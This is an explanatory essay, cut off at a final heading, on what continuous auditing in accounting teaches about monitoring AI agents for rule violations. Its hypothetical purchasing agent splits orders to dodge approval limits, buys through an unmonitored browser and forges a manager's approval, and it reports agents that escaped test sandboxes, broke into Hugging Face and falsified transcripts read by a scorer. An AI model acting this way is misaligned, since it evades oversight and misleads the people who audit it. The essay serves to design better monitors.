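# What continuous auditing in accounting teaches about monitoring AI agents for rule violations

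## What continuous auditing is, and what it means to monitor an AI agent

Continuous auditing is the use of automated tests by auditors to check a company's transactions and controls, with results at the time of an event or shortly afterwards. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or detect errors and violations, such as a required approval or a spending limit. Accountants began to build these systems in the 1980s, as company records moved from paper into online databases. Organisations that deploy AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) now have a similar problem, and some of them build similar systems. Accountants have a head start of more than thirty years, and their experience includes mistakes as well as successes. How much of it applies to software that acts on its own varies from one part of the system to the next.

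### The yearly audit and why computers strained it

An ordinary audit is an independent check of a company's accounts, done after the transactions have taken place. Britain began to require audited accounts for shareholders in 1844, and the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required independent audits of public companies, according to Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi's *Continuous Auditing* (2018), which reprints many of the field's main articles. Auditors cannot read every invoice, so they draw a sample, compare each item with its supporting documents, and judge whether the accounts as a whole are free of material error, meaning error large enough to change the decisions of people who rely on them.

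Internal auditors, who work for the company and test its controls, follow a similar schedule. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), their professional association, describes the usual approach in *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (2025) as retrospective and cyclical, with tests that may come months after the activity being tested. At Siemens, the German engineering group, the audit plan for the company's business software had a cycle of 18 to 24 months.

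In an essay in the 2018 collection, Bumgarner and Vasarhelyi describe how each generation of computers took away something auditors had relied on. Auditors could not read magnetic tape by eye, and someone could alter its data without leaving a trace. Time-sharing systems let people reach the data without entering the building. By the late 1980s companies kept records at several sites at once, often with no paper original. Many auditors responded by "auditing around the computer", which meant asking for printouts and working as before. Alles, Tostes and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous auditing*, found this habit still surprisingly common two decades later.

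The other problem was timing. Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper, who built an early monitoring system at AT&T, objected that a yearly audit may gather its data long after the company has recorded the events. That delay may be tolerable for a business that closes its books once a year and changes slowly. Alles, Tostes and colleagues call the cost of delay intolerable for banks, traders and card issuers, which handle billions of dollars every day, and report that these firms moved to checks close to the time of the transaction before most others did.

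### Auditing, monitoring and assurance

In 1999 the Canadian and American institutes of accountants (CICA and AICPA) jointly published a definition that later authors still start from. Under this definition, a continuous audit is a method by which independent auditors give written assurance about a matter management is responsible for, through a series of reports issued at virtually the same time as the underlying events or shortly afterward.

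Parts of this are out of date. Vasarhelyi and two co-authors argued in 2010 that electronic communication had made the written report redundant, and that nobody would now choose the word "continuous", since it promises a frequency that is hard to achieve and that most users do not need. Bumgarner and Vasarhelyi reversed the second point five years later, writing that the technology for checks close to real time already existed and that some systems would be hard to audit without them. The IIA advises matching the interval to the risk and to the business cycle. A company might check for duplicate invoices daily, test payroll every pay period, and test purchase-card spending monthly, when the card statements arrive. An AI agent can go from request to order in minutes, so the same reasoning leads to much shorter intervals.

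The definition also allows confusion between three activities that use much the same software. They differ in who runs the tests and who relies on the results.

*Continuous monitoring* is management's job. The people who run an operation, and the compliance and risk departments that oversee them, test their own controls and act on what they find. *Continuous auditing* is done by auditors, who are not responsible for the operation they test. *Continuous assurance* is the wider service of giving others justified confidence. In the IIA's scheme, internal auditors provide it to the board and senior management, partly through their own continuous auditing and partly by checking that management's monitoring works. Auditors can do less where management monitors thoroughly and reliably, and should do more where it monitors little.

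The technical difference between a system for auditors and one for managers can be small, as it was at AT&T. After the auditors had their system, it became clear that managers could use the same analysis, and the company built them a second system, Prometheus, on the same technical base. According to Bumgarner and Vasarhelyi's reconstruction, which they admit is loose, both systems tracked the share of telephone bills that the billing process completed and checked the sequence of bills. The auditors used the sequence check to look for fictitious bills, while the managers used it to follow production.

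By these definitions, a company that deploys an AI agent and runs its own checks on it is doing continuous monitoring, whatever it calls the product. The checks become auditing when someone independent of the deployment runs them.

### A short chronology

Continuous auditing is usually traced to Groomer and Murthy's *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (1989), which proposed embedded audit modules, sections of code inside a company's own programs that continuously capture whatever information an auditor would want. *Online Computer Auditing Through Continuous and Intermittent Simulation* (1981) had already described a technique that simulated an application's instructions while the application was processing a transaction, so that an auditor could check its controls immediately.

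AT&T Bell Laboratories was developing a monitor for large database systems at the same time, and its paper *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989) is dated October. The paper usually cited is Vasarhelyi and Halper's *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991), which reported on a working system that drew its figures from AT&T's billing reports. Alles, Tostes and colleagues credit that article with the first proposal, which is a little generous given the two earlier papers, though it does describe a system that auditors used. In *CPAS/CCM experiences* (1996), Vasarhelyi explained that tests an auditor would normally perform once a year ran every day, and the auditor stepped in only when something failed. He called this "audit by exception".

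The 2006 Siemens pilot monitored controls instead of transactions. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had created a need for formal opinions on whether companies' internal controls were adequate. Modern business software lets users override control settings for good reasons, such as letting one account temporarily exceed its credit limit, so a control that was on in January may be off in March. Alles, Brennan and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls*, built a prototype that compared the settings with an approved baseline every night, and found that preventing floods of alarms was one of the critical tasks.

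Professional guidance came some time after the practice began. The IIA issued its first guide to continuous auditing in 2005 and a second edition in 2015. The third and current edition took effect on September 25, 2025. It recommends that auditors use AI, for example to find anomalies in large sets of transactions.

### AI agents, and one that buys office chairs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as software, databases and payment systems. Typically, a language model receives an instruction, decides on an action, calls a tool to carry it out, reads the result and decides on the next action, until it finishes the task or gives up. The ordered record of inputs, outputs and tool calls is the agent's *trace*. A *runtime monitor* is a system that checks the trace against *norms* while the agent is still working. Norms are any rules the agent is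 expected to follow, whether they come from law, company policy, the user's instructions or custom.

Take a company that lets an AI agent do its routine purchasing. Employees write to the agent with what they need, and the agent searches suppliers' catalogues, compares prices, fills in an order and sends it. It works under three rules:

- It may not place an order above $1,000 without a manager's approval.
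- It may not split an order to stay below that limit.
- It may not buy from a supplier that the company has not approved.

Now an employee asks for twelve office chairs at $150 each. The $1,800 order needs approval. The agent asks for approval, gets no answer, and an hour later places two orders with an approved supplier, each for six chairs at a total of $900. Each order satisfies the spending limit and the supplier rule. To see that the agent broke the rule against splitting orders, a reviewer has to compare the two, and preferably read the unanswered request as well. But the company's order records might look almost the same if two departments had each asked for six chairs on the same afternoon, and in that case nobody would have done anything wrong.

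### Counting hits and misses

An *exception* is a transaction or action that fails a test. It may be a real violation or a *false alarm*, as with the two departments and their chairs. An *alert* is the message that tells someone about an exception (older auditing papers say "alarm"). Three figures describe how well a monitor separates real violations from false alarms, and how hard that is to do.

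Say the agent places 10,000 orders in a year, and 50 of them break a rule. The *base rate*, the share of all items that are violations, is 0.5%. The monitor flags 200 orders, and people check all of them and find 40 violations and 160 false alarms. The monitor's *precision*, the share of flagged items that are violations, is 40 out of 200, or 20%. Its *recall*, the share of violations that it flagged, is 40 out of 50, or 80%, so it missed 10 violations.

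The monitor's precision is low, with four out of five flags wrong, mostly because violations are rare. It wrongly flagged only 160 of the 9,950 proper orders, about 1.6%. If 500 of the 10,000 orders had broken a rule, and the monitor had still caught 80% of violations and wrongly flagged 1.6% of proper orders, its precision would have been about 72%. A monitor's precision on one company's agent is therefore a poor guide to its precision on another's, unless the base rates are close.

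Recall is harder to measure than precision. The company learns the precision by investigating the alerts, but to learn the recall it must find the ten violations among the 9,800 orders that raised no exception, which nobody normally checks.

### How far the likeness goes

Both kinds of system exist because a business produces more activity than people can read, and most of it follows the rules, so software checks it first against written rules. The IIA's examples of control tests include flagging every purchase-card transaction that exceeds the cardholder's limit or involves a prohibited merchant. Its case study on manual journal entries adds a check for entries that someone appears to have split to evade an approval threshold. An internal auditor could run these tests on the purchasing agent's orders with hardly any change, so for that agent the two kinds of system overlap almost completely.

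Agent monitoring is less like accounting outside the order form. An accounting transaction has fixed fields: an amount, a date, a supplier, an account and an approver. An agent's trace contains prose, code and search results in no set order, and the agent may find a route to its goal that nobody thought to list. If the manager does not approve the chairs, the agent could ask the supplier to invoice $999 now and the rest as "delivery" next month. It could also rent the chairs or, if it has write access to the list of approved suppliers, add a supplier. Some of these actions clearly break a rule and some arguably do not, but a test on the order amount would catch none of them.

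Mistakes in accounts can also usually be reversed. A bookkeeper corrects a wrong entry with another entry, and a company can often recover a duplicate payment. But an agent cannot take back an email that gave a supplier its competitors' confidential prices.

Neither difference is absolute. Money wired to a fraudster is often gone for good, while the company can probably cancel the chairs. Auditors have also moved beyond fixed fields. The IIA now suggests using language-processing software to search contracts for missing terms and internal messages for signs of collusion. Still, the differences matter for audit by exception. As Chan and colleagues describe it, when the system raises no exception, auditors assume that the controls are working and that nothing materially abnormal has happened. That assumption is only as good as the tests' coverage of the ways things go wrong, and good coverage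 is easier to believe in for a record with twenty fields than for an agent that can write to anyone.

### Earlier proposals to audit AI continuously

Several researchers have already tried to apply continuous auditing to AI, though mostly to systems other than agents. *AuditMAI* (2024), by Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, borrows from it most directly. It is a blueprint for the infrastructure that continuous AI audits would need. They took finance as a model because AI audits were mostly manual, laborious and done once. They drew their requirements from workshops with partners in two industrial projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key facts from environmental permits, and its staff wanted to know, for example, how the system's average confidence changed over time. In the other, small companies pooled health data on a shared platform, and one audit question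 was whether the platform had run its consent check when it collected the data.

The consent question is what accountants call a control test, similar to asking whether a manager approved an order. But most of the work concerns what comes before any test: choosing what to record, collecting it automatically from components that use different formats, and letting people without technical training query it. Waltersdorfer and colleagues built a prototype of part of the blueprint and judged the methods for continuous AI auditing immature.

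Developers may not record what auditors need in the first place. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 machine-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They chose projects whose code or discussions showed some concern for privacy, fairness, transparency or safety, so if anything the sample should make the field look better than it is. Even in these projects, developers did not log the measures an auditor would need, such as whether a model treats groups of people equally. Of 5,733 calls to specialised software libraries for these purposes, 89.3% concerned privacy and 2.1% fairness. Foalem and colleagues then proposed what such applications should log and asked practitioners about the proposal. The replies were favourable, but only 22 practitioners responded, a response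 rate of 0.8%.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, come closest to the problem of the purchasing agent. They include autonomous agents among the systems that need auditing after release, and they propose using statistics to estimate the risk that a deployed system violates stated constraints when the data are noisy and the right answers arrive late or never. Their main worry is how to define the constraints. They give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found it biased against Black defendants, while its developer found it fair, because they used different definitions of fairness. On safety, they say that much research still relies on people knowing unsafe behaviour when they see it, which is of little use for automated testing.

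This is a position paper with a research agenda, and neither of the two earlier projects monitored an agent at work. Together they cover what to record and how to reason about uncertain violations. Accountants have far more experience with what happens once alerts start to arrive.

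## What the monitor can see

A monitor can raise alerts only from evidence it receives. Designers of continuous auditing systems have collected this evidence in three main ways: from inside the audited program, from copies of the program's reports, and through a read-only connection to the running system. The choice determines much of what auditors can find later and how soon they can find it.

### Code inside the audited program

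The embedded audit module that Groomer and Murthy proposed in 1989 runs as part of the company's own application, so it can read every field of a transaction during processing and store whatever the auditors have asked for. Chan and colleagues mention using the captured data for compliance tests, which check whether a control worked, and substantive tests, which check whether the recorded amounts are right.

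In the purchasing example, a module inside the ordering program would run when the agent submitted its second order for six chairs. It could look up the first order and save both for an auditor. The other two designs provide this information later and in less detail.

Vasarhelyi warned that probes can slow down large operational systems, and advised companies to install them when they were due to change the system anyway. The people the module is meant to check may also be able to tamper with it, since a programmer who can alter the ordering program can probably alter the module too. Each new version of the program may need a new version of the module.

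Vasarhelyi also suggested, in a footnote, a way to avoid some of the interference. Databases keep backup and recovery records for rebuilding the data after a failure. Auditors could copy those records to a separate workstation and read individual transactions there, without adding code to the application.

### Copies of reports at AT&T

AT&T's Continuous Process Audit System put no audit code into the application at all. It worked in five steps:

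1. An analyst studied the standard reports that the billing system already produced, and chose the fields worth collecting.
2. Someone added a line to the mainframe's job-control instructions (the script that tells it which programs to run and where to send the output), ordering an extra copy of each report for the auditors. According to Vasarhelyi, this line was the only intrusion into the application.
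3. The copy went into an electronic storage bin. A gateway computer checked the bin every ten minutes or so and mailed new reports to the auditors' workstation.
4. On the workstation, a small program written for that particular report found the chosen fields in the text and put their values into a database.
5. Queries turned the values into metrics, such as the number of bills due to go out and the number held back because of serious data errors. The workstation compared each metric with a standard and showed an alarm if the metric exceeded it.

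The auditor could also open the copied reports, or browse nested flowcharts of the billing process that showed the day's figures along the flows. This made it easier to trace an alarm to the stage where something had gone wrong.

The billing system issued most of these reports once a day, so even with a check every ten minutes, the auditors' figures were about a day old at worst. The larger limitation was that the reports mostly gave totals. Two chair orders of $900 raise the day's purchasing total by $1,800, as would a single order for the full amount. Vasarhelyi knew of the problem, and another footnote in the same paper describes a manager with authority up to $1,000 who repeatedly breaks purchases into smaller parts. The paper's remedy was to keep statistics on the approvals themselves, which a report of totals does not contain.

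Vasarhelyi called this approach *measurement* and contrasted it with *monitoring*, which had a narrower meaning at AT&T than it has in "continuous monitoring". Measurement takes figures from what a system produces in its ordinary cycle. Monitoring checks the process while it is running and can interrupt or alter it, which requires audit modules inside the system. Vasarhelyi treated the two as ends of a range and planned to move from measurement towards monitoring.

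AT&T began with measurement partly because the developers judged that building on the mainframe would be too intrusive and expensive. The first system they audited was also changing quickly, and the auditors did not yet know what they wanted to test. Novices were used to working from a few days of data, so they asked for snapshots and began to ask for more only after they had seen trends on the screen. Probes installed at the outset would have built those early, rather poor tests into the mainframe, where they would have been hardest to change. In 1996 Vasarhelyi was still writing about the embedded modules in the future tense.

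### A read-only layer at Siemens

For the 2006 pilot at Siemens, Alles and colleagues built an independent system on top of the company's SAP business software, with read-only access to its application tier. Large business systems commonly have a database at the bottom, an application tier that applies the business rules in the middle, and user screens on top. A monitor that queries the application tier gets data in the form the software uses, and its builders need to know less about how the underlying database tables fit together.

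With read-only access, the monitor cannot change an order or a setting, even by mistake or if someone takes it over. That should make the owners of the business system more willing to let it in. The staff who run SAP do not need access to the tests or the results, but they still control the system that answers the monitor's queries.

The pilot checked the control settings only once a night, so it could also miss temporary changes. If someone switched off the approval requirement at ten in the morning and switched it back on at noon, the nightly comparison would find nothing wrong. To catch that, the monitor would also have to read the software's log of changes or check the settings more often.

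The three designs trade closeness to the transaction against independence from the people who run the system:

| | Embedded module | Report copies (AT&T) | Read-only layer (Siemens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | During the transaction | After each report, usually daily | At each query, nightly in the pilot |
| Load on the audited system | Extra code in every transaction | One more copy of each report | Queries, which can run at quiet hours |
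| Exposure to tampering | Anyone who maintains the application may be able to alter the module | Tests are out of reach, but someone can falsify the source data | Tests are out of reach, but someone can falsify the source data |
| Cost of change | High: developers must alter and retest a working application | Low for a new test, higher if a report's layout changes | Low for a new test, higher if the business software changes |

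In 2018, Chan and colleagues still described continuous auditing as work done shortly after the event. They expected a second wave of systems to analyse transactions as they occur, as card companies do when they accept or refuse a charge.

### Standing between the agent and its tools

For an AI agent, the nearest thing to an embedded module is an interceptor, a program that every tool call must pass through before it reaches the tool. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes one called C-Trace, built to check four principles of European data-protection law, such as the need for consent before marketing. C-Trace intercepts each tool call and each message the model writes, labels the event with its purpose and the kinds of personal data it contains, adds it to the trace, and tests it against what happened earlier in the conversation. It keeps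 two traces. The agent continues working from a trace that contains only what C-Trace let through, while compliance reviewers have one that also includes the events it blocked or edited.

An interceptor avoids much of the trouble accountants had with embedded modules. It sits outside both the model and the tools, so nobody has to change either. It also adds very little load: C-Trace's checks took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, while a single call to a model or tool takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. AT&T's worry about slowing down the audited system hardly applies to these checks, but it does apply if the monitor is itself a large language model.

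Interception also gives some protection against an agent that misreports its own actions. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) places the monitor between the agent's planner and the component that executes its tool calls. Even if an attacker has diverted the planning, the monitor receives the call the agent actually makes and does not depend on the agent's account of it.

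Reading that call correctly is harder than reading an accounting record, because an audit module finds the amount in the amount field, while an interceptor must often work out from prose what an event contains. With perfect labels, C-Trace stopped every violation in its tests. Kahani and colleagues present this as a check of the logic, not a guarantee for real use. When they removed 10% of the labels at random, up to 12% of the violations got through, depending on the rule and the application. When they removed half, up to 60% did. The check for undeclared purposes missed no violations however many labels were removed, but the experiment had left the purpose labels intact. When labels were wrongly added at a rate of 10%, C-Trace raised false alarms on up to 16% of harmless conversations.

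### Reading the record afterwards

Reading stored traces resembles AT&T's use of report copies. A human or software reviewer gets the record after the agent finishes, or at intervals while it works, without slowing the agent. A trace usually contains more than AT&T's totals did. For the twelve chairs, it would include the request for approval, the hour without an answer and the two $900 orders, in order.

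Unlike AT&T's billing program, an AI agent may try to influence how auditors judge it. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the evidence available to outside investigators. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and the safety research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had worked hard to find ways to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed that a scorer would read them. METR found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

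A company that relies on stored traces therefore needs to know what writes them. If the agent can write to the file, the trace is partly the agent's own account of what it did. The program that runs the agent should write the trace instead and immediately send it to storage that the agent cannot alter.

### Written reasoning and internal activity

Accountants seldom have direct evidence of why somebody split an order, but a monitor of AI agents might. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act, and the monitor can read it. An agent that splits one purchase and an agent that buys for two departments may place orders that look the same, but only the first would have reason to write that two smaller orders will not need approval.

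There is fairly good evidence that reading this reasoning helps a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only the agent's actions, and that longer chains of thought usually made misbehaviour easier to detect. But the most advanced models it tested were only "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommended investing in the method alongside existing safeguards. It warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and that developers could lose it depending on how they build future models.

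*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. It adds that, according to OpenAI, a monitor can learn less from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can work out how to split an order without writing down the steps, a monitor that reads its reasoning may find no sign of the plan.

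This is one reason developers have turned to the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The cheapest tool is an *activation probe*, a small classifier that checks those numbers for a pattern associated with a particular behaviour. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe costs almost nothing to run, whereas a second language model that reads everything could double the bill, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), probes form the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring. The higher layers are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, after which people respond.

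Other tools translate activations into readable text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the result is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed their case studies by other means. However, the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so it does not directly require a description to be true or even readable.

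Lindsey writes that the worry about models putting less of their reasoning into words makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. It is less clear how far a company could rely on such a monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, and that researchers poorly understand how well they work and where they fail. An activation monitor might give a company reason to look at the chair orders, but it would be a poor substitute for comparing them.

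A transcript can still be read after the agent has stopped, but activations can be examined later only if someone saved them or can run the model again. After the Hugging Face incident, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. As far as Henry could find, nobody examined that model's internal activity.

### The tool nobody connected

Suppose the IT department gives the purchasing agent a web browser to compare prices on suppliers' sites, and nobody tells the people who run the monitor. The manager does not answer the request for the twelve chairs. The agent then uses the browser to log in to an approved supplier's web shop, orders all twelve, and charges $1,800 to a card stored in the company's account.

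An embedded module in the ordering program never runs, because no order goes through that program. A copy of the day's order report looks normal, and a read-only check on the business software shows that the approval rule is switched on. None of the three designs would report an exception, so an auditor who investigates only exceptions would conclude that the control had held, although it held only for the orders that reached it.

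An interceptor on the ordering tool alone does no better, because it records a request for approval and nothing after it. An interceptor that covers all the agent's tool calls also receives the browser session, but as a series of clicks and typed text, and it raises an exception only if someone has written a test that recognises a checkout page. The stored trace may be complete or have a gap, depending on whether the program that runs the agent records every call or each tool keeps its own log.

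The agent's written reasoning could be the most informative source here, since it might contain the whole plan, but it might also contain nothing. A probe on the model's activations might also detect this evasion if its designers had trained it on similar ones. Neither could establish that the supplier had accepted the order and charged the card. The card statement would, perhaps a month later, by showing a payment that matches no order in the company's books. AT&T's auditors used a related method when they compared counts from successive stages of the billing process. The card statement is useful because the bank produces it independently of the agent and the people who configured it.

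In computer security, *complete mediation* means that every consequential action has to pass through the check. The AI Security Institute defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. If an action bypasses the monitor, people lose the evidence that action would have provided, however good the monitor's tests are.

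Kekatos and colleagues showed how easily this happens. Their simulated agent planned medical evacuations and handled casualty records, which had to stay within a set of approved networks. At its strictest setting, the monitor stopped every attack they designed. They then looked for other routes to the same result. Three of the five tools that could place a record somewhere bypassed the location check: the tools for creating a record, copying it and deriving a summary from it. An agent could copy a record straight to a forbidden network. It could also open a connection to that network while there was no protected record to leak, then create the record.

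Kekatos and colleagues found each of the three gaps in a different way, one of them because a live agent carried out the forbidden sequence unprompted. They concluded that "three accidents are not a method" and wrote a coverage test, which uses each record-placing tool to put a record in a forbidden place and requires the monitor to refuse. All five tools now pass. The test is worth copying, but it covers only the tools someone has listed, and a browser or a command line can do things that nobody thought to list. For the purchasing agent, it would be safer to remove the stored card from the web shop, so that the ordering program is the only way to pay.

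Mediation also fails when the monitor is switched off. In OpenAI's account of the July break-in, which Henry quotes, the company's chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but it was not running. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can rerun the event to test it. The account still suggests that companies should track the share of agent activity their monitors cover. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a broader, public measure of how well the company can oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems.

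### Who gave the approval?

A monitor that receives every action can still accept bad evidence. Suppose the agent can fill in the ordering program's field for the manager's approval. It orders all twelve chairs at once and enters the manager's name. The record shows an $1,800 order with an approval, so a test that looks only for an approval finds nothing wrong.

Kekatos and colleagues found the same weakness in their own system. The agent's tools included the operations for granting authority to release a record. The agent granted itself that authority and then released the record, and the release passed the check for prior authority. They fixed this by having the monitor record who issued each authorisation and accept only those from someone other than the agent. They treat this *trustworthy attribution* of evidence as a separate requirement, alongside complete mediation and correct rules.

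C-Trace applies the same principle to customers. If a customer tells the agent that they agreed to marketing emails yesterday, the monitor does not count the message as consent. Only the application's own consent mechanism, such as an opt-in form, can create a consent record. Vasarhelyi similarly wanted AT&T's planned system to count electronic authorisation signatures and spot-check them. The approval for the chairs should come from the manager's own account, through a channel the agent cannot write to. It should also name the order it covers, so that the agent cannot reuse last week's printer approval for the chairs.

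## Turning rules into tests a machine can run

Even with trustworthy evidence, a program can't raise an alert until someone has written a test for it to apply. Experienced auditors keep much of their method in their heads, including which invoices look odd and what explanation would satisfy them. Before a program can make the same checks, someone has to write all of that out as conditions on recorded data.

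### How audit judgment became code

The AT&T team first interviewed auditors and read their working papers and reports to learn which steps they took and what evidence they required. It then used techniques from expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning) to draw out rules that the auditors followed but had never written down. Once a basic version was running, the team added more rules as auditors used it. Vasarhelyi calls the knowledge the team sought "diffuse". The team needed a much wider set of experts than it had expected, and the cost of describing each system and keeping the rules up to date became very important.

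One of Vasarhelyi's examples is a rule for a billing system. The value of the bills sent out should equal the value received for billing, minus whatever failed the data checks, and minus any increase (or plus any decrease) in the amount the system is holding back. If $10 million comes in, $200,000 fails the checks, and the amount held back grows by $300,000, the system should bill $9.5 million.

That sum is easy to program, but it is harder to decide how far the real figure can differ from the expected one before an auditor should be concerned, because the expected volume changes with the day and the season. Vasarhelyi thought most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set such standards, and would have to develop them by running a system like AT&T's.

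The Siemens researchers used the term *formalizability* for the extent to which someone can state an audit procedure precisely enough for software to carry it out. Alles and colleagues concluded that people grossly underestimate how much of an audit can be formalized. But the existing audit programme mixed formalizable work with work that needed judgment, and the team had to redesign parts of it to separate the two. For example, if an instruction is to check that approval limits are "in place and reasonable", software can confirm that a $1,000 limit is in place, but a person still has to decide whether that amount is reasonable.

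*Continuous IT System Auditing*, a master's thesis (Walker, 2015), reports that an audit team at Siemens first estimated it could automate 25% of the audit process, and later found it could automate 68% of "auditing actions". The thesis takes the 68% figure, which is often repeated, from a 2012 paper by Vasarhelyi and colleagues. The team reached 68% partly by redesigning the manual procedures, so the figure applies to the redesigned audit, and a different redesign might have given a different figure. The team also expected some of the remaining 32% to become unnecessary, because daily automated tests would give stronger evidence than a visit every two years.

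The figure counts audit steps, not hours or the violations that the automated steps would find. Walker nevertheless enters it in a table as a 68% saving in labour, worth $271 million over five years. That estimate holds only if the automatable steps take as long as the others, and they may well be quicker. The thesis also cites the 2006 pilot, in which about half the controls needed little or no change for automated testing and roughly another quarter would have worked after redesign.

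### Three desks at $400

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent for three desks at $400 each. The $1,200 purchase needs approval, but the agent places three separate orders with the same approved supplier on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The simplest test looks at one order at a time:

```
Single-order test
flag order o  if  amount(o) > 1000  and  o has no approval
```

It passes all three desks. A second test adds up recent orders from the same supplier:

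```
Weekly-total test
T(o) = sum of the amounts of all unapproved orders
       from the same supplier as o, in the 7 days up to and including o
flag order o  if  T(o) > 1000
```

The total is $400 on Monday, $800 on Tuesday and $1,200 on Wednesday, so this test flags the third desk, after the agent has ordered the other two.

The weekly-total test also flags the canteen, which buys $400 of coffee and milk from one supplier every other day. After the first week, the canteen's total never falls below $1,200, so every later delivery raises an exception even though nobody has split a purchase.

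The company can narrow the test, but each change makes the test easier to evade. If it adds up only orders for the same product, the canteen's coffee and milk no longer count together, but neither do desk tops and desk legs. If it covers three days instead of seven, the agent can evade it by placing orders more than three days apart. Even without these changes, an agent can evade the test by buying the desks from two approved suppliers.

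As with the twelve chairs, the agent's trace may settle what the order records cannot. If the agent asked for approval to buy three desks, got no answer, and then started buying desks one by one, the sequence gives it away:

```
Open-request test
flag order o  if  the agent earlier asked for approval to buy x,
                  nobody has approved x since,
                  and o contains some or all of x
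```

This test doesn't flag the canteen, and it fires on Monday, when the agent orders the first desk. It would also catch the agent that bought twelve chairs as two lots of six. But it misses an agent that splits the order without ever making a request, so the company still needs the weekly total. Both tests also need a reliable way to recognise that "desk, oak, 140 cm" in an order is one of the desks in the request.

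### Rules over sequences

Many of the rules that matter for agents have this form. Reading a customer database is harmless and so is sending an email, but an agent that does one and then the other may be leaking data. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that the thing to govern is therefore the agent's whole path through a task. They write each policy *j* as a function:

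```
π_j (A, P, s*, Σ)  →  a number from 0 to 1
```

The number is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. The inputs are:

- *A*, the agent's identity, with whatever the company has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner;
- *P*, the path so far, which lists each completed step with its type, input and output;
- *s\**, the action the agent proposes to take next, whose result nobody knows yet;
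- Σ, facts about the organisation that no single agent's path contains, such as what other agents have done.

For the third desk, *A* is the purchasing agent, *P* contains the unanswered request and the first two orders, and *s\** is the new order for $400. If a second purchasing agent at the company has been buying desks from the same supplier, its orders are in Σ. The function might return 1 if the weekly total would exceed $1,000, and 0 otherwise. In practice the monitor would keep a few running values, such as the total for each supplier, and update them after every step instead of rereading the whole path.

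A list of permitted tools is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It can forbid the agent to place any orders, but it cannot forbid a particular order because of what happened earlier. An instruction in the agent's prompt does not fit the scheme, because it makes some paths less likely but does not evaluate the action or stop it.

Kaptein and colleagues combine the policies into one score, the probability that an action violates at least one of them:

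```
v = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2)…(1 − π_n)
```

If twenty policies each return 0.05, the combined score is about 0.64. The paper warns that a large set of policies could therefore block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula gives a true probability only when the policies are independent, and spending policies seldom are. For example, the weekly-total and open-request tests would often fire on the same desks for the same reason.

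A bigger difficulty is that nobody yet knows the probabilities. A score of 0.7 should mean that about 70% of such actions are violations, and checking that would take many traces in which people had marked the real violations. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company whose engine of this kind treats its scores as a measure of severity instead. The paper has no experiments. Most of its example policies return only 0 or 1, which suggests that companies could use the scheme without calibrated probabilities, as a tidy way to write down rules that depend on history.

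The scheme also assumes that agents do not plan around the monitor. Kaptein and colleagues thought this assumption reasonable for the agents of March 2026 but called it fragile, because an agent might learn to take steps that each score low but together reach a forbidden result. Splitting an order is a modest example. The assumption is hard to defend now that the agents in OpenAI's July incident have tried to falsify transcripts they expected a scorer to read.

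To run such rules, a program needs a language for order in time. Computer scientists have used *temporal logic* for this for decades. It adds operators such as "always" and "at some earlier point" to ordinary logic. C-Trace, the interceptor for European data-protection rules, has a simple example. Once a person has asked a company to erase their data, the agent must never mention that person again:

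```
always ( erasure(s)  →  always not mentions(s) )
```

Read literally, the rule refers to the whole future, and a monitor cannot wait for that. Kahani and colleagues therefore turn it round, so that it looks only backwards:

```
violation  if  mentions(s)  and, at some earlier point, erasure(s)
```

The monitor can now check for a violation at each step using what it has already recorded. Rules that require something to happen later are harder to check. If the agent must send a receipt after every order, the monitor can't report a missing receipt until a deadline passes or the task ends.

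### VIGIL on labelled runs
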